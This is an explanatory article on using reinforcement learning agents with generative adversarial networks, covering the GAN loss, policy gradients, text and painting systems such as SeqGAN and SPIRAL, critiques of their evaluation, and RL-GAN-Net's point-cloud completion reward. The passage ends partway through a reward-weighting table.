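# Reinforcement learning agents in generative adversarial networks: steering generation and designing the reward

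## What is a GAN, and why put a reinforcement learning agent in it?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method for training a neural network to produce new data that resemble an existing collection, such as photographs, melodies or molecules. It uses two networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real collection. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving in response to the other.

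In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Since 2016 researchers have combined it with GANs, usually by rewarding the agent according to the discriminator's output. Their main reason is that the generator in the original design learns from derivatives of the discriminator's output, which cannot reach it when it produces text, brush strokes or computer programs. Cao, Sheng and colleagues (2023) give a second reason in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, arguing that fitting a data set leaves out much of what people want from a generator. For instance, a chemist looking for drugs wants molecules that are not in the data set.

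### The game and its loss

Let $p$ be the probability density of the real data and $q$ the density of the generator's output. The generator $G$ receives a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and returns a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ returns a number between 0 and 1. The two networks play for a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

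The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a score near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a score near 0. In each round of training, the discriminator takes one or more gradient steps to raise $V$, then the generator takes a step to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per round because it required the least computation.

In practice, the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. The game's fixed point stays the same, but the gradients are much stronger early in training, when the samples are bad and $D(G(z))$ is close to 0. To see why, write $D = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the discriminator's raw output, or logit. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $\ell$ is $-D$, which is nearly zero for these samples, while the derivative of $\log D$ is $1-D$, which is nearly one.

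### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the generator stands still and the discriminator can be any function at all. The loss is then an integral over possible samples:

$$V = \int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

The value of $D$ at one point places no constraint on its value at another, so it is enough to maximise the bracket separately at each $x$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

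$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The right-hand equation follows because $D^*/(1-D^*) = p/q$. The logit of the best discriminator is therefore the log-density ratio, which is the log of how many times more likely the sample is under the data than under the generator. If an image is three times as likely under the data, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 and its logit is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If the image is three times as likely under the generator instead, the output is 0.25 and the logit is about −1.1. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that training never computes either density. The discriminator learns the ratio only by learning to tell data samples from generated ones.

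Putting $D^*$ back into the loss gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal game therefore has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Training real networks is not guaranteed to reach this solution. The loss is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the classical conditions for convergence do not hold. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives a toy example of failure to converge. One player changes $x$ to lower $xy$, the other changes $y$ to raise it, and with very small simultaneous steps $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$ forever.

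### Where the gradient stops

An ordinary GAN passes information from discriminator to generator by the chain rule. For a generator with parameters $\theta$ and output $x = G_\theta(z)$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log D(G_\theta(z)) = \frac{\partial \log D(x)}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor gives, for every pixel, how much the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The second gives how each parameter changes each pixel. This feedback is rich, since a single 64 by 64 colour image yields over 12,000 numbers.

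Neither factor helps when the generator writes text. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one. A tiny change in $\theta$ shifts the probabilities slightly but almost always leaves the drawn word unchanged, so the second factor is zero nearly everywhere. The first factor describes a slight change to the word, but as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observed in *SeqGAN*, a limited vocabulary probably contains no word that corresponds to such a change.

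When a generator produces brush strokes or programs, the gradient stops at a later step, when software renders the image. *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPIRAL, an agent that paints by sending commands to existing graphics software. Each painting command consists of eight discrete choices, including the stroke's end point on a 32 by 32 grid, the pressure and the brush size. The discriminator receives only the rendered picture. Its gradient reaches the pixels but not the commands, because the painting software provides no derivative of pixels with respect to commands.

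Reinforcement learning is one of several ways past this obstacle. For text, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* also lists replacing the random draw with a smooth approximation, or generating continuous values and decoding them into words. For painting, *Neural Painters* (2019) describes a neural network that imitates the painting program and lets gradients pass through it. This removes the need for reinforcement learning and provides a gradient for every stroke, whereas SPIRAL had one reward at the end and needed several multi-processor machines. But the agent then learns on a copy of the program, and in one result it relied on a thicker brush than it could actually use.

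### Learning from a score alone

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ given the state $s$, which is what the agent observes. For a text generator, the state is the words so far and the action is the next word. For SPIRAL, the state is the canvas and the action is the next stroke. A complete run of actions $\tau$ earns a total reward $R(\tau)$. SPIRAL's reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the discriminator's score for the finished picture.

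The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a run. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$:

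$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, derives it at greater length. The reward is used only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. It can come from painting software followed by a discriminator, or from any other black box. The simplest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE, runs the policy, scores the result, and makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely.

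The agent gets one score instead of the thousands of numbers in a gradient, so a good stroke in a bad picture gets the bad picture's score. The usual remedy is a value network, which predicts the reward still to come from a given state. Subtracting its prediction from the reward that follows gives the advantage, meaning how much better the run went than expected. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. SPIRAL has both a discriminator, which scores the sample and so sets the reward, and a value network, which predicts that reward. A later version, in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019), also rewards the agent after each stroke for the improvement in the discriminator's score. These rewards add up to the final picture's score minus the blank canvas's,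 so the total still depends only on how the picture turns out.

Three more tools recur in this field. The first is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of runs, and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the batch was collected. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with a 20 per cent limit and −0.39 with no limit.

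Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that work) and gives each the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The saving is large because a language model's value network is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Raising every output's score by the same amount does not change the advantages, because only differences within the group count.

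A KL penalty penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that maximising reward alone makes a language model's output distribution collapse. With the penalty, training approximates a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers now omit the penalty when training models to reason.

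### How close a GAN already is to reinforcement learning

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value network, the critic. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) showed that a GAN is formally an unusual actor-critic method. The actor sets every pixel of an image, and the environment randomly shows either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. A value network that predicts this reward from the displayed image therefore acts as a discriminator. For the match to be exact, the actor must not see the real image, because it could copy it. The value network must also train on the GAN's classification loss, and the actor must skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

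In this environment, the actor's images don't affect the reward, so its expected reward is always one half and its true policy gradient is always zero. The value network cannot learn this from examples. It learns to associate certain features with reward, the actor moves towards those features, and when the reward doesn't increase, the value network lowers its estimate for them. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this loop, since the two networks have complementary objectives in ordinary actor-critic training.

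The systems in the rest of this subject differ by treating the discriminator's output as the reward itself, so the agent's actions do affect its reward, at least until the discriminator's next update. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* had already called the generator's training "a strange kind of reinforcement learning" because the generator receives gradients of its reward and the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. A reinforcement learning agent trained against a discriminator that is still learning also has a changing reward, but it doesn't receive the gradients.

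### Two places for the agent

The agent can be the generator, as in SeqGAN for text and SPIRAL for pictures. The policy then produces all of the system's output, which the discriminator's score shapes. SPIRAL also gives some evidence that training on such a score can work better than training on a more obvious measure. Ganin and colleagues had agents redraw a given handwritten digit, rewarding some with the discriminator's score and others directly for a small pixel-by-pixel difference. Those trained on the discriminator's score learned faster and ended with the smaller pixel difference. The reward can also include terms beyond the discriminator's score. For free drawing of digits, the team added a small penalty for each new continuous run of strokes and a penalty for leaving no visible stroke.

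Alternatively, the agent can choose the latent vector fed to an already trained GAN, as in RL-GAN-Net, which completes partial 3D shapes. The generator's parameters stay fixed, so the agent can only select among outputs the generator can already produce. The argument from broken gradients is weaker here, because a GAN's generator is differentiable with respect to its latent vector, and the discriminator's gradient could in principle reach that vector. Reinforcement learning therefore needs another justification, such as a reward from external software that provides no derivatives.

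### What can go wrong with the score

Reward hacking is gaining a high reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. For example, if a discriminator has learned that real restaurant reviews often name the waiter, a policy could raise its score by putting a waiter's name in every sentence, even though this makes its reviews worse.

Mode collapse occurs when a generator comes to produce only a few kinds of output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* illustrates it with data that form several clusters of points on a plane. The generator produces one cluster at a time and moves to another when the discriminator learns to reject the first. Total collapse is rare. Partial collapse is more common, and can produce a batch of pictures that show the same dog from different angles.

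If the discriminator is frozen, meaning it no longer trains, the policy can maximize its expected reward by collapsing onto the highest-scoring output. The expected reward is an average of scores weighted by how often the policy produces each output, so it cannot exceed the highest score. If one review scores 0.62 and a thousand others score 0.60, the best policy writes the first review every time. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) proves the same result for the GAN loss. Training the discriminator could counteract collapse because, by the formula for $D^*$, as the generator repeats an output, $q$ rises at that point and the best discriminator's score there falls. This only helps if the discriminator is updated often enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

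The agent learns from the discriminator's score, but even a perfect discriminator measures only how closely a sample resembles the data set. The score doesn't measure whether a review is true or a molecule is useful, and if the data set is dull, dull samples score well. The score is also relative to the current generator, so 0.7 early in training represents a different level of resemblance from 0.7 late in training.

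In practice, a discriminator estimates the density ratio from limited samples and can overfit or underfit like any classifier. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that deep networks tend to be extremely confident, especially on inputs constructed to mislead them, and a policy trained to raise the discriminator's score keeps producing such inputs. Freezing the discriminator keeps its scores comparable over time, but leaves errors that the agent can find. Continuing to train it can correct those errors, but changes the reward while the agent is still learning from it.

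## How does a generator learn when the discriminator's verdict is its reward?

Yu and colleagues designed SeqGAN as an alternative to maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a text generator. Under maximum likelihood, the generator always predicts the next word from the opening of a real sentence, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. But when the finished model writes, it continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A GAN avoids it because the discriminator scores text that the generator wrote unaided.

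SeqGAN generates text one token (a word or character) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the new state, so each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. The discriminator scores only finished sequences, so the reward is zero until the sequence $Y$ is complete. The reward then equals $D(Y)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $Y$ is real. The policy is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence one token at a time, and the discriminator is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of tokens.

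The generator is first trained by maximum likelihood on real sequences. It then produces fake sequences, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The two networks then train alternately. The generator produces sequences and takes policy-gradient steps, using the discriminator's scores as rewards. It then produces new fakes, and the discriminator trains on these and an equal number of real sequences.

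### Spreading one score over a sentence

One score for a whole sentence doesn't indicate which words earned it. SeqGAN estimates the value of each token by finishing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores. These are Monte Carlo completions, and in the experiments the generator itself wrote them. If $Y_{1:t}$ is the text up to token $y_t$, $T$ is the full length and $N$ is the number of completions, the value of choosing $y_t$ is

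$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big) & t < T \\[2ex] D(Y_{1:T}) & t = T \end{cases}$$

where every $Y^{(n)}$ begins with $Y_{1:t}$ and continues at random.

Suppose a generator trained on restaurant reviews writes "The soup was Tuesday", and the discriminator gives it 0.10. With five completions per token and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

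| Text so far | Scores of the five completions | Value of the latest token |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The soup | 0.85, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The soup was | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The soup was Tuesday | none needed | 0.10 |

Without completions, all four tokens would receive 0.10, but with them only "Tuesday" receives the low value, because the first three words usually led to acceptable sentences.

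Although all these values are positive, the update does not make "Tuesday" more likely on average, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. Suppose that after "The soup was" the policy writes "cold" with probability 0.8, for a score of 0.85, and "Tuesday" with probability 0.2, for a score of 0.10. The average score is 0.70. In a softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, the expected policy gradient for a word's raw output is the word's probability times its value minus the average, or $0.8 \times 0.15 = +0.12$ for "cold" and $0.2 \times (-0.60) = -0.12$ for "Tuesday".

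The method takes a lot of computation, since a 20-token sentence with 16 completions at each position except the last needs 305 discriminator scores. Its value estimates are also noisy when $N$ is small. If two of the five completions of "The soup was" had ended in "Tuesday", the value of "was" would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.55.

### A test against a known distribution

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on an artificial language. They gave an LSTM random parameters, called it the oracle, and had it generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. They then generated 100,000 sequences with each trained generator and used the oracle to compute their average negative log-likelihood. A lower number means the oracle would be more likely to produce such sequences.

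Random tokens scored 10.310, the generator trained by maximum likelihood 9.038, and SeqGAN 8.736. Yu and colleagues also trained a policy on BLEU, a fixed formula that measures how many of a text's short word sequences occur in reference texts. That policy scored 8.946, worse than SeqGAN with its learned reward. SeqGAN's improvement over maximum likelihood was statistically clear but small. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported a score of 5.750 for real sequences from the oracle, so SeqGAN covered about 9 per cent of the distance from maximum likelihood to real data.

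The result looked stronger on Chinese poems. Seventy experts judged 20 poems from each source. They thought humans had written 54 per cent of SeqGAN's poems, compared with 42 per cent of those from a model trained by maximum likelihood and 60 per cent of the real poems.

These gains depended on enough likelihood training beforehand. When Yu and colleagues cut it to 20 epochs (passes through the data), far short of convergence, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically. The generator's text was still nearly random, so the discriminator confidently rejected it and almost every action earned the same low reward. Training also became unstable when the generator took many steps between discriminator updates.

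### Predicting the score instead of sampling it

*ACtuAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017), short for "actor-critic under adversarial learning", replaces the completions with a value network. This network estimates, for every possible next token, the score that the discriminator will give the finished sequence. The policy learns from these estimates at each step.

The value network learns by temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction moves towards the prediction one step later. Its target for the token $y_t$ is

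$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid Y_{1:t})\,\hat{Q}(Y_{1:t}, a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the network's own estimate and $\pi$ is the policy. Only at the last token does the discriminator's actual score take over. In the soup example, if the network already predicts 0.85 for "cold" and 0.10 for "Tuesday", its target for "was" is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.70$. This matches the value from five completions, but no one had to write any. Over many updates, information from the final score travels back to the earlier tokens.

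The estimates are less noisy than completions but can be biased, since an error in a late prediction spreads to the earlier ones. Goyal and colleagues compute the targets with slowly updated copies of the policy and value network, so that neither network reacts too strongly to the other's latest changes. They also penalise the value network when its estimates for different tokens spread too far from their mean, because a vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of words and the policy almost never samples most of them. Training failed without this penalty.

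On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, ACtuAL lowered the negative log-likelihood of test sequences from 152.9 to 149.4. It also did slightly better than likelihood training on three other tests. But the policy had first trained by maximum likelihood, and the best runs kept a likelihood term in the loss. On Chinese poems, ACtuAL fitted the training data worse than the baseline (32.7 against 29.8) and the test data slightly better (31.8 against 32.2). This pattern is typical of regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. The results therefore support using adversarial training to supplement maximum likelihood, but provide little evidence about whether it could replace it.

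### Richer feedback

When a discriminator is far better than the generator, all of the generator's sentences score close to zero and the policy has little to learn from. Three designs from 2017 and 2018 changed the reward or gave the generator more information. (A fourth, ORGAN, added a task reward.)

RankGAN, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, rewards a sentence for its rank in a group. A network turns each sentence into a list of features and measures its similarity to a human-written reference. The generated sentence competes with human-written ones, and its reward is a softmax share:

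$$P(s \mid u, C) = \frac{e^{\gamma\,\alpha(s,u)}}{\sum_{s' \in C \cup \{s\}} e^{\gamma\,\alpha(s',u)}}$$

Here $\alpha(s,u)$ is the similarity of sentence $s$ to reference $u$, $C$ is the set of competitors, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the highest similarity dominates. The final reward averages this share over several references. RankGAN still uses Monte Carlo completions for unfinished sentences. It scored 8.247 on the oracle test.

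Guo and colleagues' LeakGAN gives the generator access to the discriminator's internal features. At each step, a module called the manager receives the features of the text so far and sets a direction in which they should move. A second module, the worker, picks the next word and earns a reward for moving the features in that direction. In the oracle test, the features consist of 1,720 numbers per text, which contain far more information than a single score.

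Guo and colleagues also rescaled the completions' scores by rank, so that tiny differences between low scores still mattered. In a batch of 64, their formula gives the top sequence 0.997, the middle one 0.5 and the bottom one 0.002, however close the original scores were. On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, LeakGAN scored 7.038 with 20 tokens. With 40 tokens, it scored 7.191 and SeqGAN scored 10.310. LeakGAN was already ahead after likelihood training, before the adversarial phase began, so part of its lead came from the architecture.

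*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the task to filling in blanks. Its discriminator scores every filled-in word, and the reward for each is $\log D$, so no completions are needed. The discriminator must also receive the original text with its blanks. Otherwise, given "the director director guided the series", it cannot tell which "director" the generator added, because the original could have been "the associate director guided" or "the director expertly guided", and it gave both words the same probability. A value network used as a baseline reduced the variance of the gradient estimates by a factor of ten. MaskGAN's training also began with maximum likelihood.

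### Drawing through a renderer

Maximum likelihood training requires examples of the sequences that the generator should produce. Text supplies them, but a collection of handwritten digits contains only images, with no record of the strokes. Ganin and colleagues therefore could not pretrain SPIRAL, their painting agent, this way. They could still train it without recorded strokes because its discriminator compares finished pictures with real ones.

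Ganin and colleagues found the original GAN loss hard to optimise here, so they used a Wasserstein discriminator, which can return any real number instead of a probability. It learns to score real images higher than generated ones on average, with a limit on how steeply its score can change between similar images. Its loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would add 10 to every reward without changing the loss. Ganin and colleagues removed this ambiguity by pushing the average score across real and generated images towards zero.

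A Wasserstein discriminator works best when it is updated more often than the generator, but SPIRAL had to call its painting software repeatedly to make each picture. It therefore ran up to 64 painting processes in parallel and stored their pictures in a buffer, so the discriminator could train on them more than once. SPIRAL used a value network to divide credit among strokes, because completing partial pictures to judge each stroke would have required many more calls to the software.

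The agent can also learn to reproduce a given image, which both the policy and the discriminator then receive as input. Agents rewarded for small pixel-by-pixel distance failed to learn on characters from 50 alphabets, on faces and on simple 3D scenes, even though this distance is in theory an optimal discriminator for the task. The learned discriminator worked on all three. Ganin and colleagues suggest that this is because pixel distance treats all images equally far from the target as equally good, even if some are closer in meaning, while a learned score can rise toward those closer in meaning.

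In the 3D scenes, this reward guided the agent through a large search. An object can have any of 589,824 combinations of type, position, size, colour and action, and the agent takes 20 steps. The agent reconstructed unseen scenes almost perfectly, whereas a general-purpose random search failed even after thousands of attempts per image.

The faces were less successful. Twenty strokes produced a blurry likeness with the right background, hair colour and head position, but later strokes completely covered many of the early ones. Ganin and colleagues suspected that a single final reward gave too little guidance about early strokes. *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* confirms the general problem, reporting that with a reward only at the last step, reinforcement learning stops helping once a drawing gets too long.

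### Quality and diversity together

SeqGAN, RankGAN and LeakGAN all beat maximum likelihood on the oracle test, but the test is seriously flawed. Because the oracle never changes, it rewards collapse just as a frozen discriminator does, and a generator that only repeats the oracle's most likely sequence gets the best possible score. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) by changing one setting of an ordinary likelihood-trained model.

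The setting is the temperature, a number $\alpha$ that divides the model's raw outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a choice between two words at 0.8 and 0.2 becomes one at about 0.94 and 0.06. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the text safer but more repetitive, and it requires no further training.

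| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, as Caccia and colleagues report it | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, as Yu and colleagues report it | 9.04 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Real sequences from the oracle | 5.75 |
| Maximum likelihood at temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood at temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.4, the likelihood model scored better than every GAN and even the real data, which would be impossible under a sound measure of resemblance to real data. At 0.001, it had the best score while generating the same sequence repeatedly. The two likelihood baselines also differ by 0.36, more than SeqGAN's original advantage of 0.30.

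To compare the models fairly, Caccia and colleagues sampled from each one at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. One model clearly beats another only if it has better quality at every level of diversity. On the artificial language, they measured diversity by the likelihood a generator gave to unseen real sequences, because a generator that no longer produces some kinds of sequence gives those kinds low probability. The likelihood model beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and the team's own GAN across the whole range.

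News sentences gave the same result. The team measured quality by BLEU and repetition by Self-BLEU, which compares each generated sentence with the others. At a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood model scored 0.32 on BLEU for five-word sequences and 0.41 on Self-BLEU. LeakGAN was worse on both, at 0.27 and 0.51. SeqGAN repeated itself less, with a Self-BLEU of 0.27, but its BLEU was only 0.09, so comparing it with the likelihood model required the full temperature curve. The curve favoured the likelihood model over all the GANs trained by reinforcement learning.

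Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. The team built a GAN that combined improvements from several earlier systems and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The best versions had the smallest learning rates and long likelihood training, so adversarial training had changed them little. The generator's output also became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent improvement in earlier work may therefore have come from a loss of diversity, which lowering the sampling temperature can produce without adversarial training. Guo and colleagues had sampled from LeakGAN at a lower temperature than they used in training.

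Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* by testing simplified versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN on 600,000 short sentences. They tried up to 100 configurations of each model and retrained the best one seven times. None did convincingly better than an ordinary language model, and adversarial training consistently made results worse. They also showed that BLEU does not detect damage to a text's meaning. Human ratings have a different limitation, because judges who see one sentence at a time cannot notice when a model keeps writing the same few good sentences. This limitation also applies to the human evaluations of SeqGAN's poems and LeakGAN's news.

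Both comparisons used text generated without a prompt. In a task such as translation, the input largely determines the output and diversity matters less, so these results don't show whether an adversarial reward could help there.

### Training without maximum likelihood

If the best GANs stayed close to their likelihood-trained starting point, their results might reflect that pretraining more than the adversarial training. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) introduces ScratchGAN, which starts from a generator that has not been trained on real text by maximum likelihood.

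This was the situation in which SeqGAN had struggled, because a discriminator can easily reject a whole sentence of near-random words. ScratchGAN's discriminator scores every opening of the sentence as well. A one-word or two-word opening can look real even when the full sentence does not, so the generator receives useful feedback from the beginning. For each token the reward is

$$r_t = 2D(\hat{x}_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) - 1$$

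which runs from −1 for a certain fake to +1 for a certain real. The policy maximises the sum of current and future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Very large batches reduced the noise in the gradient and brought the largest improvement. Regularizing the discriminator also helped, by keeping it from memorising the training sentences.

None of 50 training runs with different random starting points diverged or collapsed. To measure quality and diversity together, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues turned real and generated sentences into vectors and computed the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of the two sets. A lower score is better, and on news sentences ScratchGAN scored 0.015, against 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without likelihood training.

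The comparison with maximum likelihood was mixed. ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance across temperatures, but the researchers had also used this measure to choose their best models, which weakens the evidence. When they trained a new language model on each system's output and tested it on real text, the likelihood model's output was more diverse. ScratchGAN also had a perplexity of 154 on real news sentences, compared with 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. This measure favours maximum likelihood, which optimises it directly, but the gap is large. In a later version of their paper, Caccia and colleagues cite the ScratchGAN experiments as further support for likelihood training.

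An identity in the ScratchGAN paper helps explain why maximum likelihood is so hard to beat. With $p$ for the data distribution and $q$ for the generator's,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log q(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log q(x)\big]$$

The left side is a policy gradient whose reward is the density ratio, and the right side is the gradient of maximum likelihood. A perfect discriminator provides this ratio as $D/(1-D)$. Using it as the reward would therefore give the generator the same update, on average, as maximum likelihood, with added noise from sampling its own text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped that an imperfect, learned discriminator would do better by generalising to good sentences absent from the training data. Their experiments showed that such a reward can train a language model from scratch, but did not show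 that the resulting model is better than one trained by maximum likelihood.

In 2025 the approach returned with large pretrained models, for example in generative adversarial distillation, where a language model learns to imitate a stronger one.

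## How does a separate agent steer a GAN that is already trained?

A laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of 3D coordinates on the object's surface. Where something blocks the scanner's view, the cloud has a hole. *RL-GAN-Net* (Sarmad, Lee and Kim, 2019) trains a reinforcement learning agent to fill such holes. The agent chooses the latent vector for a GAN that can already produce complete shapes, rather than placing points itself. The generator and discriminator stay frozen while the agent learns.

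### Training the parts in order

Sarmad and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on point clouds of complete cars, aeroplanes, chairs and desks. Its encoder compresses a cloud of 2,048 points into 128 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into points. They then trained a GAN on the encodings of complete shapes, because earlier work had found this more stable than training on raw points. The GAN's generator produces new 128-number encodings, which the decoder can turn into shapes.

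The agent, which is trained last, receives the encoding of a damaged scan and returns a latent vector. The generator turns this vector into a clean encoding, from which the decoder produces the completed shape.

Sarmad and colleagues made the latent vector a single number to keep the agent's action simple, and they report that using 6 or 32 numbers made no difference. With one number, everything the generator can produce lies along a curve in the space of encodings, so the agent's job is to find the point on that curve that gives the right shape.

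The agent learned by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. A text generator's policy assigns a probability to every word, but a DDPG policy outputs one action directly. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes a latent number for a scan, and a little random noise shifts it so that the agent tries alternatives.
2. The system generates the shape, computes the reward and stores the attempt in a memory.
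3. A value network trains on 100 stored attempts at a time, learning to predict the reward from the scan's encoding and the latent number.
4. The policy shifts its output in whichever direction raises the value network's prediction.

With $s$ for the scan's encoding, $\mu_\theta$ for the policy, $a$ for the latent number and $Q$ for the value network, the fourth step follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

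Each episode here ends after one action, so DDPG's value network only has to predict the reward for that action. In most uses of DDPG, the network must also account for rewards from later steps.

### A reward with three parts

If $P$ is the damaged scan, $\hat P$ the completed cloud, $E$ the encoder and $z$ the latent number, the reward is

$$r = -100\,d_{CH}(P,\hat P)\;-\;10\,\lVert G(z)-E(P)\rVert^2\;+\;0.01\,D(G(z))$$

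The first term uses the Chamfer distance, which finds each point's nearest neighbour in the other cloud and adds up the squared distances. The second term measures the distance between the generated encoding and the scan's encoding. The third is the score from a Wasserstein discriminator, the type SPIRAL used. Sarmad and colleagues chose the weights based on each term's typical size, so that no term would dominate.

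Both distances compare the output with the damaged scan, not with the complete original. A correct completion therefore loses some reward for every point it adds in the hole, because those points have no close neighbour in the scan. The discriminator's term can offset this loss, since a complete chair should look more realistic than a chair without legs.

The shape that earns the highest total reward depends on how the terms are weighted. Suppose a scan shows half a chair, and the generator can produce three candidates with the invented measurements below. The last three columns give the total reward when the discriminator's weight is 0.005, 0.01 or 0.5, with the other weights unchanged.

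| Candidate | Chamfer distance | Encoding distance | Discriminator score | Reward at 0.005 | Reward at 0.01 | Reward at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken chair that fits the scan | 0.020 | 0.10 | 20 | **−2.9** | −2.8 | 7.0 |
| Complete chair | 0.030 | 0.12 | 180 | −3.3 | **−2.4** | 85.8 |
| Complete aeroplane | 0.080 | 0.40 | 200 | −11.0 | −10.0 | **88.0** |

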